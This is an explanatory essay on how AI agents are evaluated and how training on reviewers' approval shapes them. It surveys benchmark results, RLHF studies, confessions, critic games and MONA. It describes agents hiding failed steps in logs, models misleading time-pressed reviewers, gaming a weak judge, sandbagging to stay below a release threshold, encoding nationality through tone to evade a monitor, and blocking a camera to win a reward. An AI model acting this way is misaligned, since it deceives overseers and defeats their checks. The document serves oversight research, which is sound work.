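One example is a chain about cleo, a library for building command-line programs. Request 8 asked for three decorators, labels that a programmer places above a function, in this case to turn it into a command. Each decorator had to work alone, and GPT-5.6 added them correctly. Request 9 asked for the three to work together on one function and didn't mention using them alone.

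GPT-5.6 began request 9 in a new conversation, with no memory of the previous one. It considered whether anything depended on the old behaviour and looked through the project's history. It found that the latest commit had just added the decorators, and concluded, "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve." It redesigned them, saw all 41 of the application's visible tests pass, and submitted. The new feature worked, but two of the decorators that request 8 had required to work alone no longer did, and they stayed broken for the rest of the chain.

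A user who tried out the new feature would have accepted this work. In 38.5% of the benchmark's chains that went wrong, the first failure was of the same kind, with every test for the new request passing and only earlier behaviour broken. Checking whether the agent did what the user had just asked wouldn't have revealed these failures.

These figures depend on the hidden tests being fair. Language models wrote the requests and checked them against the tests, and no person has yet reviewed them. When Cuadron and Gupta had a model examine the 4,787 failed requests, it attributed 795 of them, about one in six, to tests that were stricter than the request or conflicted with it. The true failure rates may therefore be somewhat lower. The benchmark also covers only Python, and many of its projects are small, so the rates may not apply to other kinds of work.

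### Asking another model to review the code

A company could have a second agent review each change. To test this, Cuadron and Gupta collected 109 wrong implementations from each of the ten agents and paired each with a correct implementation of the same request by the same agent. The ten models then reviewed all of the implementations without being told which agent had written each one. They could write and run tests, so they had more evidence than a reader of a final report.

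The models were right 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The highest J was 0.15, for Claude Opus 5.5, and most were below 0.06. The models differed mainly in which mistake they made. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 95% of the wrong implementations. GPT-6 Astra accepted only 40% of them, but it also rejected 58% of the correct ones. As with the reviewer of identical reports, the stricter models caught more failures mostly because they rejected more implementations, both correct and wrong.

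Here, though, the two pieces of code in each pair differed, and the hidden tests could distinguish them. The result therefore shows what these reviewers failed to do with the information they had, and a better reviewer might do well on the same pairs. The task was also harder than ordinary code review, because every wrong implementation had already got past the agent that wrote it, so the obvious mistakes would mostly have been gone.

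Each GPT model accepted 68–82% of its own wrong implementations but only 37–52% of the other agents', even though the author wasn't identified. This may be because a model interprets a request the same way when reviewing as when writing, so it repeats the assumption that caused the mistake. If so, a reviewer from a different developer would be better, though it would still have been weak in this experiment.

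The experiment had no human reviewers. A developer who knows the project might remember that the decorators have to work alone, and that kind of knowledge would make premise 2 false. The 53% figure comes from models reviewing code they hadn't seen before, so it would be a mistake to apply it to people.

### One message from outside

Cuadron and Gupta also measured how much a small amount of outside information helps. After a failed request, the agent received a message that external verification had failed, without explanation, and had one chance to repair the work before the next request. In the main version of the experiment, average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from one percentage point for GPT-5.6 to 22 for GLM-5.3, and for three of the ten agents it could have been due to chance.

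The message contains only one bit of information, which the agent's own report and tests couldn't supply because it comes from tests that distinguish a true assumption from a false one. In a separate check on three agents, starting a new conversation on the broken code without the message didn't help.

The number of mistakes the agents repaired depends on how the researchers ran the experiment and what they counted. In some versions, the agent continued the conversation in which it had made the mistake. In others, as in the main benchmark, it started a new conversation and had to work out from the code what it had done before.

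| Version of the experiment | What counts as repaired | No message | "Verification failed" | Failing tests named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same conversation, five agents | A failed request | not measured | 29–45% | 46–47% (two agents) |
| New conversation, ten agents | A single failing test | 8–30% | 28–60% | not measured |
| New conversation, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 | A failed request | not measured | 13–17% | 37–45% |

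The rows aren't comparable with one another, because a request can have several failing tests and an agent may repair only some of them. But within the first and third rows, naming the failing tests helped much more than the bare message did. In the third version, four rounds of the bare message repaired fewer requests than naming the tests once.

In the same-conversation version, the request after a successful repair failed 3–12% of the time, compared with 23–31% after an unsuccessful one. Some of that difference may exist because mistakes that are easier to repair are also less harmful. In the main version, repairs also increased the share of chains in which the agent broke something that had been working. The increase was three to nine points, probably because the agent was changing code it no longer remembered writing.

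Apart from the flaws already mentioned, the hidden tests were always right about whether a submission was correct, and a real user won't be. The researchers therefore also sent the message after some randomly chosen correct submissions, for two agents in the same-conversation version. When one in ten correct submissions got a false alarm, chain completion fell by at most two percentage points. When half of them did, most of the gain from the message disappeared. GPT-6 Astra completed 49% of its chains without any messages, 64% with accurate ones, and 53% with this many false alarms.

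## What training on reviewers' judgements teaches an agent

When developers train an agent on a reviewer's approval of work that rests on a false assumption, the reviewer's mistake affects how the agent handles later tasks as well as the one reviewed. Suppose the migration agent produces two versions of its report during training. One says that the export is complete and all 112 tests passed. The other adds that the agent's account might not have access to every table, so it couldn't confirm that nothing is missing. A reviewer who can't count the tables may well prefer the first, because it describes a finished job. The reward model then gives such reports higher scores, and training makes them more common.

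Both reports could describe the same export, so this preference doesn't improve how the agent moves databases. It makes the agent less likely to mention a doubt. It may also make the agent less likely to have one, because checking an account's permissions takes effort and brings no reward if the reviewer prefers reports that leave out what the agent found.

### The robot hand

An early example is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which established training on human comparisons. Its agents learned to play Atari games and move simulated robots from people's choices between pairs of short stretches of behaviour. People judged only about 0.1% of what the agents did, and a reward function fitted to their choices supplied the rest of the feedback.

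OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it appeared on video to be holding it. The evaluators assumed that the hand was touching the object, and the flat image couldn't show them that it wasn't. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth, but first they had to notice the trick and work out what information the evaluators lacked.

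Training made the movements that people approved of more frequent, whatever the reason for the approval, so the robot didn't need to intend to fool anyone. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) similarly distinguishes reward hacking from strategic deception when a language model invents references. In reward hacking, a system scores well on a stand-in for the goal while doing worse on the goal itself. Here the stand-in is an answer that looks sourced, and the goal is an answer that is sourced. Reviewers can reliably tell the two apart only by looking up the references, which takes a lot of work and which training on preferences usually leaves out. Strategic deception also requires the model to represent the difference between what it believes and what it reports, and to act on it. The migration agent had nothing to conceal, but training could still have made confident reports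 like its own more common.

### True value and apparent value

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what training does when the evaluator sees only part of what happened. Let s be a complete run of the agent and G(s) its true value to the evaluator. The evaluator sees only an observation O(s), such as a log or a report, and has a belief B about which runs could have produced it. The apparent value of the run is

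$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

A run's apparent value is the average value of all the runs that the evaluator thinks could have produced the observation, weighted by how likely each one seems. J is an agent's average true value over its runs, and J_obs is its average apparent value. Lang and colleagues show that if a given run always produces the same observation, ordinary training with unlimited comparisons favours the agent with the highest J_obs, whether or not it also has the highest J.

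An evaluator can err in either direction about a run. The overestimation error and the underestimation error are

$$E^+(s) = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)), \qquad E^-(s) = \max(0,\; G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s))$$

A bar over either symbol means its average over an agent's runs. Let π be the agent that training produces and π* the truly best agent. Then π shows *deceptive inflation* if

$$\bar{E}^+(\pi) > \bar{E}^+(\pi^*) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) > J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*)$$

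In words, the evaluator overrates its work more than the best agent's, and the work looks better as well. It shows *overjustification* if

$$\bar{E}^-(\pi) < \bar{E}^-(\pi^*) \quad \text{and} \quad J(\pi) < J(\pi^*)$$

Here the evaluator underrates the work less, but the work itself is worse because the agent put some of its effort into making a good impression. "Deceptive" in this definition refers only to the evaluator's resulting false belief, not to the agent's motives.

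Whenever training selects a worse agent over the best one, deceptive inflation, overjustification or both must appear. For any agent, the gap between apparent and true value, J_obs − J, equals its overestimation error minus its underestimation error, Ē⁺ − Ē⁻. The trained agent looks better than the best agent but is really worse, so its gap must be larger. This requires a higher overestimation error, which is deceptive inflation, or a lower underestimation error, which is overjustification.

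### When reporting a failure costs points

Lang and colleagues illustrate deceptive inflation with an agent that installs a graphics driver and then CUDA, a toolkit that needs the driver. The evaluator reads the log. The agent can run the CUDA installation command normally, so that an error message appears in the log if it fails, or in a way that suppresses the message.

The driver alone is worth 1 point, and the driver with CUDA is worth 11. If the CUDA installation fails and the log shows the error, the total is −4. Lang and colleagues don't specify how much the evaluator penalizes a suppressed error. This example assumes a penalty of one more point, so the total for a hidden failure is −5.

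Suppose the evaluator reads a log that mentions only the driver. The agent may never have tried to install CUDA, or it may have tried, failed and hidden the error. If the evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure, it would value the log at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−5) = −0.2. It would correctly value a log that includes the failure at −4. The honest log therefore scores 3.8 points lower, although hiding the failure is one point worse than reporting it. By the comparison formula given earlier, the evaluator would prefer the log without the error about 98% of the time. The same calculation applies if the agent leaves out the result of a failed check, such as a comparison of two table lists that didn't match.

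Suppose that CUDA installs successfully half the time. The agent's three main options then compare as follows:

| What the agent does | Average true value | Average apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Tries CUDA and reports any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| Stops after the driver | 1.0 | −0.2 |

Training selects the agent that hides errors, even if the evaluator is mildly suspicious. With these values, honest reporting scores higher than hiding errors only if an evaluator who sees no mention of CUDA in the log is more than 83% sure that the agent hid a failure.

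But suspicion can also do harm, as a second example shows. An agent has installed the programming language Python and now has to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the log mentions NumPy only if the installation fails. The agent can instead choose a long log that proves success, but having to read it makes a success worth one point less to the evaluator. The installation has a one-in-two chance of success. Not counting Python, which is worth the same in every case, a working NumPy is worth 5 points and a visible failure −1. Installing with the default log is therefore worth 2 points on average, and installing with the long log is worth 1.5.

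A suspicious evaluator who thinks there is only a 10% chance that a silent log means success will value the quiet installation at −0.25 points. Training therefore leads to overjustification, where the agent produces the long log even though the extra documentation isn't worth the reward it gives up. A trusting evaluator who puts that chance at 90% will value any silent log at 4.5 points. Training then teaches the agent not to install NumPy at all, because that is the surest way to produce a silent log.

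These results assume a simplified evaluator who averages over possibilities correctly and chooses between outputs consistently. Lang and colleagues consider this assumption optimistic and expect real people to cause problems at least as bad. In theory, an evaluator who knew exactly how the agent behaved would give correct feedback on average, because they would know how often something had failed when the log showed no error. But training keeps changing the agent's behaviour, so this knowledge would soon be out of date.

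### Reviewers against the clock

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect on people, using two tasks with known right answers. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training method with a reward model.) In the first task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The reviewers, 35 experienced readers, could consult the passage and had three minutes for each answer. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a problem, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could write and run their own tests. In both tasks, reviewers earned more for correct verdicts.

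For the reading task, the researchers trained one reward model on people's judgements of similar answers and another on general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming they had too few human judgements, so they based the reward on how reviewers had checked programs in a pilot. Those reviewers had used two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests for the problem. Each trained model and its untrained counterpart then attempted 250 problems, and the reviewers didn't know which model had produced each answer.

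| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Reviewers' error rate, before → after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

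True accuracy barely rose in any of the three cases. The last column covers only problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so it compares the two versions on the same problems. In the first row, the reviewers' error rate ended up above 50%, which is worse than random guessing.

Reviewers put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's outputs as the untrained model's. They used the full three minutes on answers from both versions. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. But when the trained model was wrong, its invented evidence was more convincing and its arguments no longer contradicted themselves. Its faulty programs were also harder to read, so reviewers had to rely more on their tests. Those programs often passed every test a reviewer wrote, while the untrained model's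 faulty programs usually failed the first one.

In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues used the same training method but rewarded models for true correctness instead of reviewers' approval. Accuracy improved, and the models misled reviewers far less often when they were wrong. The misleading answers therefore probably came from the difference between what reviewers approve of and what is correct.

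The study doesn't show that the models meant to mislead. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on their own models. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* treats such a result as the detector's failure to transfer from one task to another, which leaves open whether the model has some internal sign of its error.

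Both models were small (about seven billion parameters) and are now old, and the reviewers judged single answers, not the work of agents. The reviewers had all the information they needed and lacked only time. The result is more worrying for agents' plans, because reviewers of those plans are often short of both.

### Later results, and judges that are models

*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) compared six saved versions of models from two families, some trained only on examples and others also on preferences between outputs, and counted how often each faked a response instead of complying or refusing. The versions trained only on examples faked slightly more often, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44). This is evidence against a general tendency for preference training to produce faking, though six versions are too few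 to rule out a moderate effect. The result doesn't contradict Wen and colleagues, who measured how often people accept wrong answers.

Developers increasingly use language models as judges because they are cheaper than people, but an agent can learn a judge's weaknesses too. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model with a weaker model as its judge. Some tasks required sentences of a set length, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write a number such as "(12)" after a sentence, whatever its real length. Its accuracy scores rose under the weak judge but fell under a stronger one. In the published example, the model's reasoning mentions that its counts might not be exact, but its answer conceals this doubt.

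An AI judge can have the same limited view as a human reviewer. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, simulated a support desk where an agent handles refunds, and then inserted single faults into correct runs. In one fault, the agent assumed an order was eligible and issued the refund without checking. The customer sees the same reply either way, and for a full-price refund the amount is also correct.

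A model with 14 billion parameters was given only the customer's request and the final reply. When a fault left the reply unchanged, the model flagged the faulty runs and the matching runs without faults equally often, at rates between 34% and 76% depending on the type of fault, so it hadn't detected the faults. Mohammadi tested judging and didn't train an agent on the verdicts. But a reward based on those verdicts would be the same whether or not the agent checked eligibility, and if training also favoured shorter runs, the agent might learn to skip the check.

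### Giving the evaluator more to go on

When Mohammadi showed the same model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 correct runs. This works whether or not the agent knows it is making an assumption, because the missing check is visible in the record. The instructions mattered too, since the model did clearly worse when it saw every step but was asked only about the reply. It also remained poor at checking the reply itself, always catching one of four invented promises to customers but almost never the other three. A smaller model, with eight billion parameters, flagged every correct run, so the extra information didn't help it.

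These were simple faults in a scripted procedure, and the judge had the rules. In the migration, reading every step would have helped only a judge that knew exports need an administrator's account.

Another approach leaves the evaluator's view as it is and corrects for it in training. Lang and colleagues gave the learning system an exact description of what their simulated evaluator believed after seeing each log. In three of four test cases, training then found the best behaviour, where ordinary training had failed. In the fourth, the agent kept hiding errors. A successful CUDA installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the agent has suppressed errors, so the learning system couldn't infer from the feedback how much the evaluator disliked suppression. The method also requires someone to write down what the evaluator believes about unseen events, which nobody can do for an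 assumption they haven't thought of.

*RLHS* (2025) proposes collecting feedback after reviewers see a simulation of what the output leads to. This would help with consequences that people predict badly. For the migration, though, the simulation would need to include the missing tables, so whoever built it would have to know about them.

### Critics that must prove their case

A critic model points out flaws in another model's work. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had tested few such aids on subtle errors that mislead people. A critic can also learn to report flaws that don't exist if training rewards it merely for objecting.

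Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, address this with three models. The agent does the task, a critic reads the whole run and describes any deception it finds, and a verifier with fixed weights compares the critic's claim with the record. A correct accusation earns the critic c points, a correct report that nothing is wrong earns 0, and anything else, including a missed deception, costs it c points. If V is the verifier's score, the agent receives

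$$R_{\text{obs}} - \lambda V$$

where R_obs is its ordinary reward from the evaluator, who sees only part of the run, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Training updates the critic faster than the agent, so that the critic can keep up with new tricks.

The penalty has to outweigh what the agent gains by looking better than it is. In the CUDA example, hiding a failure gains the agent 3.8 points, so if the critic always catches it, λc must be above 3.8. When the critic misses a hidden failure, V is −c, which adds λc to the agent's reward. If the critic catches only half of the hidden failures, the penalties and bonuses cancel out, and no value of λ deters the agent. Li and colleagues define a stable outcome as one in which the critic always makes the highest-scoring claim and the agent has adapted to the critic. They prove that, with large enough penalties, every stable outcome is honest even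 if the verifier makes mistakes, as long as its average score for any claim stays within c/2 of the correct score.

They tested the method with models of four to eight billion parameters. On a role-playing task, it reduced deception 26.0% more than the strongest alternative. It also beat the strongest alternative at completing tasks without deception, by 15.3% on questions that required a search and by 39.8% on simulated shopping. The gains persisted when a weaker critic supervised a stronger agent. These models are small, and it is uncertain whether the advantage would hold for today's leading agents.

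The critic earns points only for deception that the record supports. This makes it harder to reward unfounded suspicion, but the critic may also earn nothing for reporting a false assumption. In the migration, a critic that reported nothing wrong would have been scored as correct.

### A separate reward for admitting faults

In December 2025, OpenAI proposed having a model follow its answer with a second output, called a confession, that reports on the first. In it, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and names any uncertainties or judgement calls. Another model scores the confession only for honesty. This score never affects the reward for the main answer, so admitting to cheating doesn't reduce any reward the model got by cheating.

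That separation removes the penalty in the CUDA example, where an honest log lowered the agent's score by 3.8 points. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) add in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that admitting a fault is usually easier than lying about it convincingly. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests. Cheating then earns more reward on average than trying to solve the task. But even if a false confession would also fool its judge half the time, an honest one that points to the exact line of the cheat should convince the judge more often, and so earn more reward on average.

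OpenAI tried this on a version of GPT-5 Thinking, with tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in only 4.4% of all cases. The share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed must be higher. If the model had misbehaved in half of the cases, for example, that share would have been about 9%. In the word-counting experiment, the same weak judge scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate as the answers got worse. By the end, the model nearly always admitted missing the required lengths.

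In a later run, Barak and colleagues found that training made the model's confessions more explicit when it had misbehaved. The model more often named the instruction it had broken instead of saying it wasn't sure. Part of this gain could come from more thorough confessions rather than greater honesty. Results got worse on one test, which checked for deliberate underperformance. The model often admitted giving wrong answers but left out that it had done so to stay below a score that would have prevented its release.

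Confessions seem best suited to assumptions that the agent recognises. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, for example, agents often cancelled a flight reservation even though they could tell that a second one also matched. A compulsory section on uncertainties might have alerted the user to that doubt, provided the user read it before the cancellation.

They help much less when the agent doesn't know it is making an assumption. OpenAI found that nearly all the missed confessions came from real confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't realised its mistake. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may answer its developers' questions honestly and still leave out a problem they never thought to ask about. The migration agent could have listed "copy every table" as an instruction, compared its export with the 38 tables it could see, and honestly confirmed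 that it had complied.

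## Rewarding the steps instead of the result

Even an honest agent can't confess to skipping a check that never occurred to it. But a supervisor who followed the agent's steps during training might have rewarded it for making that check. This is the hope behind process-based supervision. Researchers use the term for at least three practices, which differ in what they could do for the database migration.

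In one practice, people mark each step of a written solution as right or wrong, and developers train a process reward model to predict the marks. An outcome reward model is trained to predict only whether the finished solution is right.

Another is to build a system out of pieces that people understand. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, 2022) argues for this. It was published by Ought, a research organisation that was developing an AI research assistant. To help someone decide whether to take iron supplements, for example, the system would clarify the question, search for studies, discard those with a high risk of bias or an unsuitable population, and combine the rest. A person could supervise each of these steps. Similarly, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan, even though they hadn't seen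 a similar telescope succeed.

Ought gave two reasons for rewarding the steps. The first is that the results of a policy or a 30-year forecast arrive too late to train on. The second is that a capable system rewarded on a measure of success will eventually find ways to raise the measure without succeeding. The approach depends on breaking long tasks into short pieces that make sense by themselves, which Ought also explored in experiments on divided evaluation. Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that there is pressure to train all the pieces together on one overall score, because doing so nearly always improves that score. But the pieces then soon stop having roles that anyone can interpret.

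In the remaining practice, the supervisor scores each action by how useful it looks beforehand, and nothing that happens later affects the action's reward. Labeling every step isn't enough to ensure this, because training can still credit an early step with the high scores of later ones.

### Grading mathematics line by line

Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, but cancelling the threes in 13/36 gives 1/6, which is wrong. A check of the final answer would reward the first calculation and so encourage a method that usually fails.

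Uesato and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of supervision on such errors in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. According to *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), both methods led to about the same share of right answers on grade-school problems, but process supervision reduced the number of right answers that came from wrong reasoning. Lightman and colleagues then ran their own comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, harder problems and far more human feedback.

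A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions line by line. One problem asked for the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. The model called the numerator x, wrote x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, and rearranged this to 5x = 6x − 14, which gives x = 14. People marked each line as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for lines that were subtly misleading, or valid but unhelpful.

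The researchers mostly showed the labellers wrong solutions that the current reward model rated highly, because the model had to be wrong about at least one line in each. The labellers stopped at the first mistake in a solution. The collection has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

The process reward model estimates the probability pᵢ that line i is correct, and its score for the whole solution is the product

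$$p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

Twenty lines at 99% each give a score of 82%. If one of those lines drops to 10%, the score falls to about 8%.

To test the model, Lightman and colleagues generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems and had it choose one for each. It chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, more than either an outcome reward model or a majority vote among the solutions, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. On questions from recent exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for the vote.

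The two reward models had learned from different solutions, which made that comparison uneven. So the researchers trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, using their best process model in place of human labellers. Some learned from a mark on every line, some from one mark for the whole solution, and some from a check of the final answer. Marks on every line worked best at every amount of data. One mark for the whole solution beat the answer check, probably because the answer check accepted solutions that reached the right answer by wrong reasoning. The study measured only how well reward models choose between solutions, and didn't use them to train the model that wrote the solutions.

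This kind of supervision suits mathematics because the problem supplies the premises, and they can't later turn out to be false. A labeller can check each line against the problem and the lines above it, and a solution that passes every check is right. But an agent working on a company's database doesn't get its premises from the task it is given.

### Sound steps, false premise

A labeller could check the migration step by step, like a solution to a mathematics problem. The agent lists the tables and gets 38. It exports and loads those 38, runs the company's tests and, when they all pass, deletes the original. Each step follows from the one before, so the labeller would mark every step correct and training would reward them all.

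Let C be the assumption that the agent's account can see every table. The labeller's marks concern whether each step is sound if C is true. The probability that the whole plan works is

$$P(\text{success}) = P(C) \times \prod_{i} P(\text{step } i \text{ is sound} \mid C \text{ and sound earlier steps})$$

The score of a process reward model covers the product but leaves out P(C). If each of the plan's four steps (export, load, test, delete) gets 99%, the score is 96%. With the 5% rate of incomplete exports used earlier, the true average is about 91%. The error comes from the plans with incomplete exports, which the model scores at 96% even though none of them can succeed. Better labelling would raise the score to 100%, including for those plans.

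A labeller can do better by treating a missing check as a fault. She could mark "delete the original" as wrong because nothing in the record shows that the exported copy is complete. She needs to know only that exports can be incomplete, not whether this one was. Training on such labels could teach the agent to check, which training on its final report wouldn't. The judge in Mohammadi's refund experiment caught missing eligibility checks in the same way.

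Rewarding the steps works only for the kinds of failure the labeller has thought of. An agent can also earn the reward with a check that looks careful but doesn't test the assumption, such as comparing the export with its own account's list of tables.

### Approval before the result is known

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) took up scoring actions beforehand in *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). They aim to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps working together. A supervisor may see nothing wrong with any single step.

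Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such strategies because it credits each action with the rewards that follow. If sᵢ is the situation at step i, aᵢ the action and r the reward, training favours the action that maximises

$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right]$$

The second term is the expected reward from all later steps, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of distant ones. MONA drops that term and puts an approval score in its place:

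$$r^{I}(s_i, a_i) + r^{A}(s_i, a_i)$$

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the task's prospects. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn to act with the future in mind, but the foresight comes from the overseer.

In one of the paper's experiments, a model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. Another model scores the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that valid tests earn 1 point whether they are easy or thorough, and that the code then earns 1 point on easy tests and 0.6 on thorough ones. Ordinary training rewards test-writing by the total, which is 2 for easy tests and 1.6 for thorough ones, so easy tests become more common. MONA rewards test-writing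 only by the tests' own score, which is 1 either way, so the model keeps whatever habits it had unless the overseer approves of thoroughness.

Ordinary training led the model to write easy tests and code that passed them. This model earned more of the measured reward than the one trained with MONA but did worse on thorough tests that the researchers had held back. Both methods used the same scores, and under both the model tried the easy-test strategy during training.

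The second experiment uses invented loan applications. The applicant's nationality always determines the right decision, and cash flow gives the right decision 70% of the time, but the model has to ignore nationality. The model first writes a summary, and a monitor penalises any mention of nationality. The model then decides from the summary alone.

With ordinary training, the model made nearly perfect decisions while almost never triggering the monitor, because it had learned to express nationality through tone. Its summary for a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 was positive, citing a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the summary was negative, citing the very little disposable income left by the same figures. The model trained with MONA got about 70% of decisions right, and changing the nationality made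 no difference to its results.

The monitor's penalty doesn't seem to have caused this coding. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, so the model earned points for mentioning nationality, but it still used tone instead. They suspect the model was reluctant to mention nationality before training began.

The third experiment is a simple grid on which an agent has to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going in. Each box earns 1 point and each move loses 0.01, so an agent that blocks the camera with one box and then pushes in both scores higher if this takes fewer than 100 extra moves. Agents whose training credited each action with rewards many steps later learned to block the camera, and the MONA agent didn't. When the researchers made the approval scores less accurate, the MONA agent needed credit for rewards further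 ahead to do the task well, but it still succeeded without cheating over a range of these distances.

Keeping approval independent of results is important. In a variation of the loan experiment, the researchers had a fixed model make the decision from the agent's summary, then used that decision's score as the approval. The agent soon learned to use tone to steer the fixed model, and the cheating came back.

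### What MONA gives up

An agent trained this way will usually earn less measured reward, since training no longer maximises the total. It will also miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. For example, experts at first thought the Go program AlphaGo had blundered with move 37 in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, and Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be unlikely to find such a move. They designed the method for later systems whose plans people may be unable to evaluate. They didn't recommend it for the systems of January 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' reward hacking.

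MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model sometimes wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that the agent still has an incentive to influence its approval score, for example by making an action look more promising than it is. But it no longer has any incentive to influence later situations and rewards. They argue that this is progress, because single actions are easier to evaluate and usually do less damage.

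In the migration, though, the agent has no scheme for MONA to prevent. At each step, the overseer estimates how useful the proposed action will be. She approves the export because she expects a complete copy, and the deletion because she thinks she has one. The agent follows a plan she fully understands, but she is wrong about the number of tables, and she can't learn this from MONA's objective.

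MONA excludes feedback from later events, even when it could help. Suppose the agent practises on simulated companies, where customers complain if they receive emails they had opted out of. Ordinary training would lower the reward for runs that lost the opt-out list, and the agent might learn to use an administrator's account even if no supervisor understood why that worked better. MONA ignores the complaints because a reward that depends on later events can also reinforce blocking a camera. A developer therefore has to choose between an agent that may learn from facts the overseer doesn't know and one that has no incentive to exploit gaps in her knowledge.

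Overseers can still include the missing facts in the approval score. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that overseers could set up a prediction market, commission months of research or ask the agent to explain its action, since scoring for training doesn't have to happen in real time. For the migration, asking the administrator would be enough. But a better forecaster doesn't always help. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice the coded nationality, correctly predict a high reward and never mention the code to the overseer.

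### Byrnes's objections

The idea is older than the name MONA. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Steven Byrnes (2023) criticised a version he had discussed at length with Holden Karnofsky, and one of MONA's authors later confirmed that it was the same idea. In Karnofsky's version, the AI may think for hours without anyone being able to follow its reasoning, as long as it has no contact with the outside world. It then proposes a step, such as sending an email. The supervisor judges the proposal, and training adjusts only the thinking that led to that proposal.

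Byrnes initially objected that the word "process" is misleading here, because each proposal is itself the result of a process that nobody sees. During the hours it spends on a proposal, an agent could settle many questions about the user and the world without mentioning them in the email. Ought's answer to this kind of problem is to limit the hidden computation in each piece. Byrnes thinks that might make the system safe but doubts that such a limited system could do much useful work.

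He also points out that this training rewards proposals for looking better to people than they are. Karnofsky replies that this isn't the sort of behaviour that leads to an AI escaping human control, and Byrnes accepts that. But the reply is about catastrophe, and for an ordinary user with a false assumption in her plan, a proposal that looks better than it is can be the whole problem.

Byrnes and Karnofsky still disagree about another risk. To predict what a supervisor will approve, an AI has to form expectations about the future, and Byrnes thinks it will probably come to have preferences about the future too. Karnofsky considers this less likely to cause trouble than directly rewarding unintended results. In their post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah acknowledge that MONA removes an incentive but does not guarantee that an agent will lack long-term goals, since it could acquire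 them in some other way.

Byrnes feels most strongly about the practical drawbacks of this approach. He asks the reader to imagine an employee who believes, before sending each email, that the world is about to end and that his boss will then judge him on that email alone. This employee has no interest in whether the project succeeds. If he is designing an aeroplane and proposes asking a supplier about the temperature used to harden its bolts, his boss would need to know the project nearly as well as he does to recognise this as the one useful proposal among thousands of similar ones.

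Requests for information are especially hard to judge. Byrnes imagines an AI that says it is uncertain about laser safety rules and proposes buying the official standard for $225. The supervisor can't tell whether the AI is really uncertain. She can reward only the requests that seem likely to resolve an uncertainty, which may not be the ones that would actually resolve it.

In the migration, the most useful step would have been to ask for an administrator's account and count the tables. To a supervisor who doesn't know that ordinary accounts can't see some tables, the agent would appear to be asking for more access than it needs, and good security practice would lead her to refuse. She might therefore score the step that would have exposed the false assumption below the step that relied on it.

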